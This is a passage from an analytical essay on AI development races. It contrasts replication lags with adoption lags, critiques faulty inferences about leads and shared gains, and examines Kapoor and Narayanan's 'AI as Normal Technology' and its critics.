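The error is just as large if the gap shrinks over time. In the table, the leader's technology starts out four times as productive as the rival's, and the gap is the logarithm of that ratio.

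| Time since the start | Gap left, five-year half-life | Leader's advantage | Gap left, four-month half-life | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 93% | 3.6 times | 35% | 1.6 times |
| 18 months | 81% | 3.1 times | 4% | 1.06 times |
| 3 years | 66% | 2.5 times | 0.2% | 1.003 times |

The five-year half-life is Sytsma's example for a gap in technology quality, and the four-month half-life is invented for illustration. Neither is an estimate for AI developers, whose lags have looked more like a steady delay than a shrinking gap.

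A leader that believed the five-year figure might pause for 18 months to work on safety, expecting to keep most of its advantage. If the four-month figure were right, almost none of it would be left. A rival government could take drastic action against a lead that would soon have disappeared anyway. Sytsma warns against both overreacting to temporary leads and underestimating lasting ones.

### Months to match a model, therefore shared gains

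1. Rival developers match the leading AI models within months, and many publish models that anyone can download.
2. A country gets the economic benefits of AI as soon as a good enough model is available there. (Faulty step)
3. Poor countries will therefore share the gains within months.

Some benefits could arrive that quickly. Someone with a phone and an internet connection can ask a new model for medical advice on the day it comes out. But most of the growth in Latham-Proença's forecast comes from machines taking over work, and that shift also requires electricity, equipment and investment.

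In that forecast, a delay of D years divides a poorer economy's income by e^(BD), where B is the amount AI adds to annual growth. The table keeps B at 0.16 and replaces the ten-year delay with the seven-month lag between Chinese and American developers.

| | D = 10 years | D = 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Final income ratio | 4.95 | 1.10 |
| Income lost compared with no delay | 80% | 9% |
| When the gap stops growing | Year 25 | Between years 15 and 16 |
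| Cost disadvantage of machines that would produce this delay | 10 times | 1.14 times |

The last row comes from solving Latham-Proença's cost formula for the relative cost of machines, given the delay and assuming that machine costs halve every three years. A seven-month delay would mean that machines were only 14% more expensive relative to labour in poor countries than in rich ones, which is hard to believe given how much lower wages are in poor countries. The formula also counts only the time until a machine becomes profitable, but as Latham-Proença notes, real delays include installing the machine and reorganising work around it.

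A funder who accepted the seven-month figure as poor countries' adoption lag would see little reason to help them adopt AI faster.

### Slow adoption, therefore no decisive lead

1. Firms and households take decades to reorganise around a major new technology.
2. A lead in AI gives its holder power only once the whole economy uses AI. (Faulty step)
3. Nobody can therefore gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI within a few years.

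A developer can use its own model before the rest of the economy adopts it. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research would be pointless if the company normally took years to start. A government could give a new model to its hackers or weapons designers while most businesses were still deciding whether to buy it.

A rival's slow adoption can even help the leader. In the earlier example of Sytsma's flywheel, with both feedback effects at 0.2, the lead grew when the gap in use had a half-life of four years. If the rival adopted AI faster, so that the half-life was two years, the lead would eventually disappear.

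Slow adoption by firms and households doesn't establish the conclusion, but the conclusion could still be true for other reasons. A rival may be too close behind, for example, or the leader may lack the factories to turn its knowledge into weapons.

### A country's average lag, therefore a company's lag

1. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average.
2. Each developer in a country is as far behind as the country's average. (Faulty step)
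3. Any given Chinese developer is therefore seven months behind.

The average lag describes the best Chinese model at each date, while DeepSeek's own lag has ranged from about two to twelve months. Inferring a company's lag from its country's best models would also put Meta at the frontier, because other American companies are there.

Forecasters can make the same mistake with adoption lags. A supplier would have lost a lot of money by assuming that America's adoption lag of zero for ChatGPT applied to every American business.

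### Does *AI as Normal Technology* make one of these mistakes?

Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They divide the spread of a technology into four stages. The examples below come from slides that Narayanan presented at the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

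| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods and capabilities | Large language models |
| Innovation | Companies turn them into products | An AI code editor |
| Adoption | People and firms start using the products | Individuals make simple apps with AI |
| Diffusion | Organisations, laws and habits change | Extreme personalisation |

A replication lag is about who can build the technology, and that is mostly a first-stage question. An adoption lag ends when the third stage begins. The decades that Kapoor and Narayanan expect come largely from the fourth stage and from feedback between stages, as companies learn from users what to build next. So the fact that people in nearly every country used ChatGPT within days doesn't refute them.

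*A guide to understanding AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between having access to a capability and using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT got its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. This is evidence of low intensity of use, but a product change can raise use quickly. When GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, use of the reasoning models rose dramatically.

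Kapoor and Narayanan say that their argument for slow economic effects holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up." Their argument therefore doesn't depend on the replication lag. Whether developers were three months or three years apart, hospitals would still have to test new systems, train staff and satisfy regulators.

For the same reason, we can't infer from slow economic change how long a leading developer will stay ahead. When Kapoor and Narayanan discuss arms races, they worry mainly that competitors will deploy AI without enough oversight because being more careful would lose them business. They are less worried about races to develop methods, such as a contest to build the best model.

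They expect regulation to control such races among companies, as it did in food production and aviation. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety, while Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind.

Kapoor and Narayanan see no straightforward reason for a race between countries, because a country that deploys unsafe AI suffers most of the accidents itself. They compare this to nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons. The comparison works for accidents in hospitals or on roads, but not for a country that wants AI to defeat another. They explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, so their essay can't be cited as proof that no country could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

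Kapoor and Narayanan also don't claim that slow adoption protects a leader. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they write that adversaries "can match frontier capabilities within months." The same essay attributes AI's slow effect on jobs to the time firms need to build products and change how they work. They thus distinguish the months developers need to match frontier capabilities from the much longer time the economy needs to adopt AI.

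### What the critics dispute

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the economic part of the argument but not the safety part. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, he thinks that economic growth and employment still look normal, but that AI can develop dangerous abilities even its makers didn't expect. He thinks this could justify stopping companies from selling some products.

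Kapoor and Narayanan reply that their argument about misuse never depended on slow adoption, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before using a new model. The risk depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the model. They want governments to help hospitals, schools and power grids find and fix weaknesses, partly because restricting models would delay dangerous capabilities by only a few months.

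The estimate of a few months roughly matches the UK AI Security Institute's finding that open-weight models are four to seven months behind at hacking. But the essay describes the gap between the frontier and what the public can use, which is not quite a replication lag. If a leader sells access to its best model, the public gap is zero even when no rival can match that model. If the leader keeps the model private, the gap lasts until the leader releases it or a rival publishes an equivalent. Restrictions on a leader's releases can therefore delay public access for as long as rivals need to catch up, and perhaps longer if the restrictions also cover open-weight models.

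A few months could also matter more than Kapoor and Narayanan suggest. If defenders can use the restricted model during that time, they may be able to fix the most important weaknesses before attackers get an equivalent. Kapoor and Narayanan do accept that voluntary testing before release could give defenders more time.

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, objects that the argument leaves out recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan answer that many obstacles to powerful AI lie outside the system, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. They concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems achieve self-improvement.

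Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* puts the disagreement in terms of where AI learns. DeepMind's AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Waymo's cars took about two decades to develop because they had to learn from real roads. If AI research is more like chess, a developer could make rapid progress in private, but if it is more like driving, each round of progress has to wait until people have used the previous one widely.

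The adoption lag affects how long a takeoff lasts. If a takeoff lasted 20 years, a rival seven months behind would be present for 97% of it, so the leader would have little chance to finish alone. The same leader would finish a four-month takeoff before the rival began. *AI as Normal Technology* therefore does give a reason to doubt that anyone will gain a decisive lead, but that reason depends on a long takeoff rather than a long replication lag.

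AI research probably falls between chess and driving. Developers can test code and mathematical proofs without outside users, and Anthropic's policy suggests that leading companies use new models for research soon after training them. Without outside users, developers may learn much less about how to run a hospital. AI capability could then rise quickly while its economic effects came slowly, so a forecaster would need separate estimates for the two.

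Second Thoughts also suggests ways adoption could speed up. AI might adapt to existing jobs, so firms wouldn't have to reorganise around it. New companies might adopt it early and drive slower competitors out of business. These are good reasons to question the forecast that adoption will take decades, but they don't change how long one developer needs to match another.

Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That wish may explain some of the enthusiasm for the essay, but it isn't evidence about either lag.

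### When adoption data belong in a race forecast

Adoption can affect who wins a race, even though it doesn't measure how far apart the developers are. Customers' payments help fund chips, their use of the models provides data, and an army can gain an advantage by deploying a model before its enemies do. Sytsma argues that a leader may not need to have the best model if it wins the races for deployment and infrastructure. On this view, China's ability to deploy technology and build infrastructure on a large scale could give it an advantage.

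In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, the gaps in technology, use and hardware would each halve about every three and a half years if left alone. But use and technology strongly reinforce each other, with both effects set at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. As a result, the leader pulls further ahead even though its AI doesn't improve itself.

Those settings are close to the maximum, and the result was rare in the wider simulations. When a lead became very large without self-improving technology, the cause was nearly always spending on hardware. Sytsma calls cases driven only by feedback between use and technology "vanishingly rare." This suggests that adoption is worth looking at more for the revenue it brings in than for the data users provide.

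A country's adoption rate can be the wrong measure of its AI developers' revenue. When someone in the United Arab Emirates pays for ChatGPT, the money goes to OpenAI, an American developer, so high use there may bring more revenue to OpenAI than to any local rival. Use of open-weight models may bring their makers little money, because other companies can run them and keep the fees. A forecast of the AI race should therefore use each developer's worldwide revenue and how much of it the developer can spend on chips.

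Revenue also takes time to become computing power. Sytsma cites construction times of 15 months to five and a half years for data centres, and two and a half to six and a half years for chip factories. In an 18-month takeoff, most buildings paid for with new revenue would open too late to affect it. A developer could rent existing chips sooner, if other companies were willing to give them up. Adoption therefore matters more in a decade-long takeoff than in an 18-month one.

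Data from users matter most where a developer can't create its own tests. A company with millions of customers may discover problems its researchers would never have thought of, as Waymo did on real roads. User data probably help less in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many of the answers.

Military use is the clearest case for combining the two lags. Let m be the number of months by which a rival trails in development. If the leader's armed forces need u(L) months to put a new model into service and the rival's need u(F), the rival trails in military use by

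m + u(F) − u(L).

Suppose the rival is seven months behind in development and waits for its own model. If its forces need 12 months to put the model into service and the leader's need 24, the rival will start using the capability five months before the leader. If its forces need 60 months, it will start 43 months after the leader.

The figures for u have to come from the two armed forces concerned. An average across 139 countries and two centuries of technologies such as tractors, telephones and spindles cannot replace them, and neither Sytsma nor Kapoor and Narayanan provide better figures.
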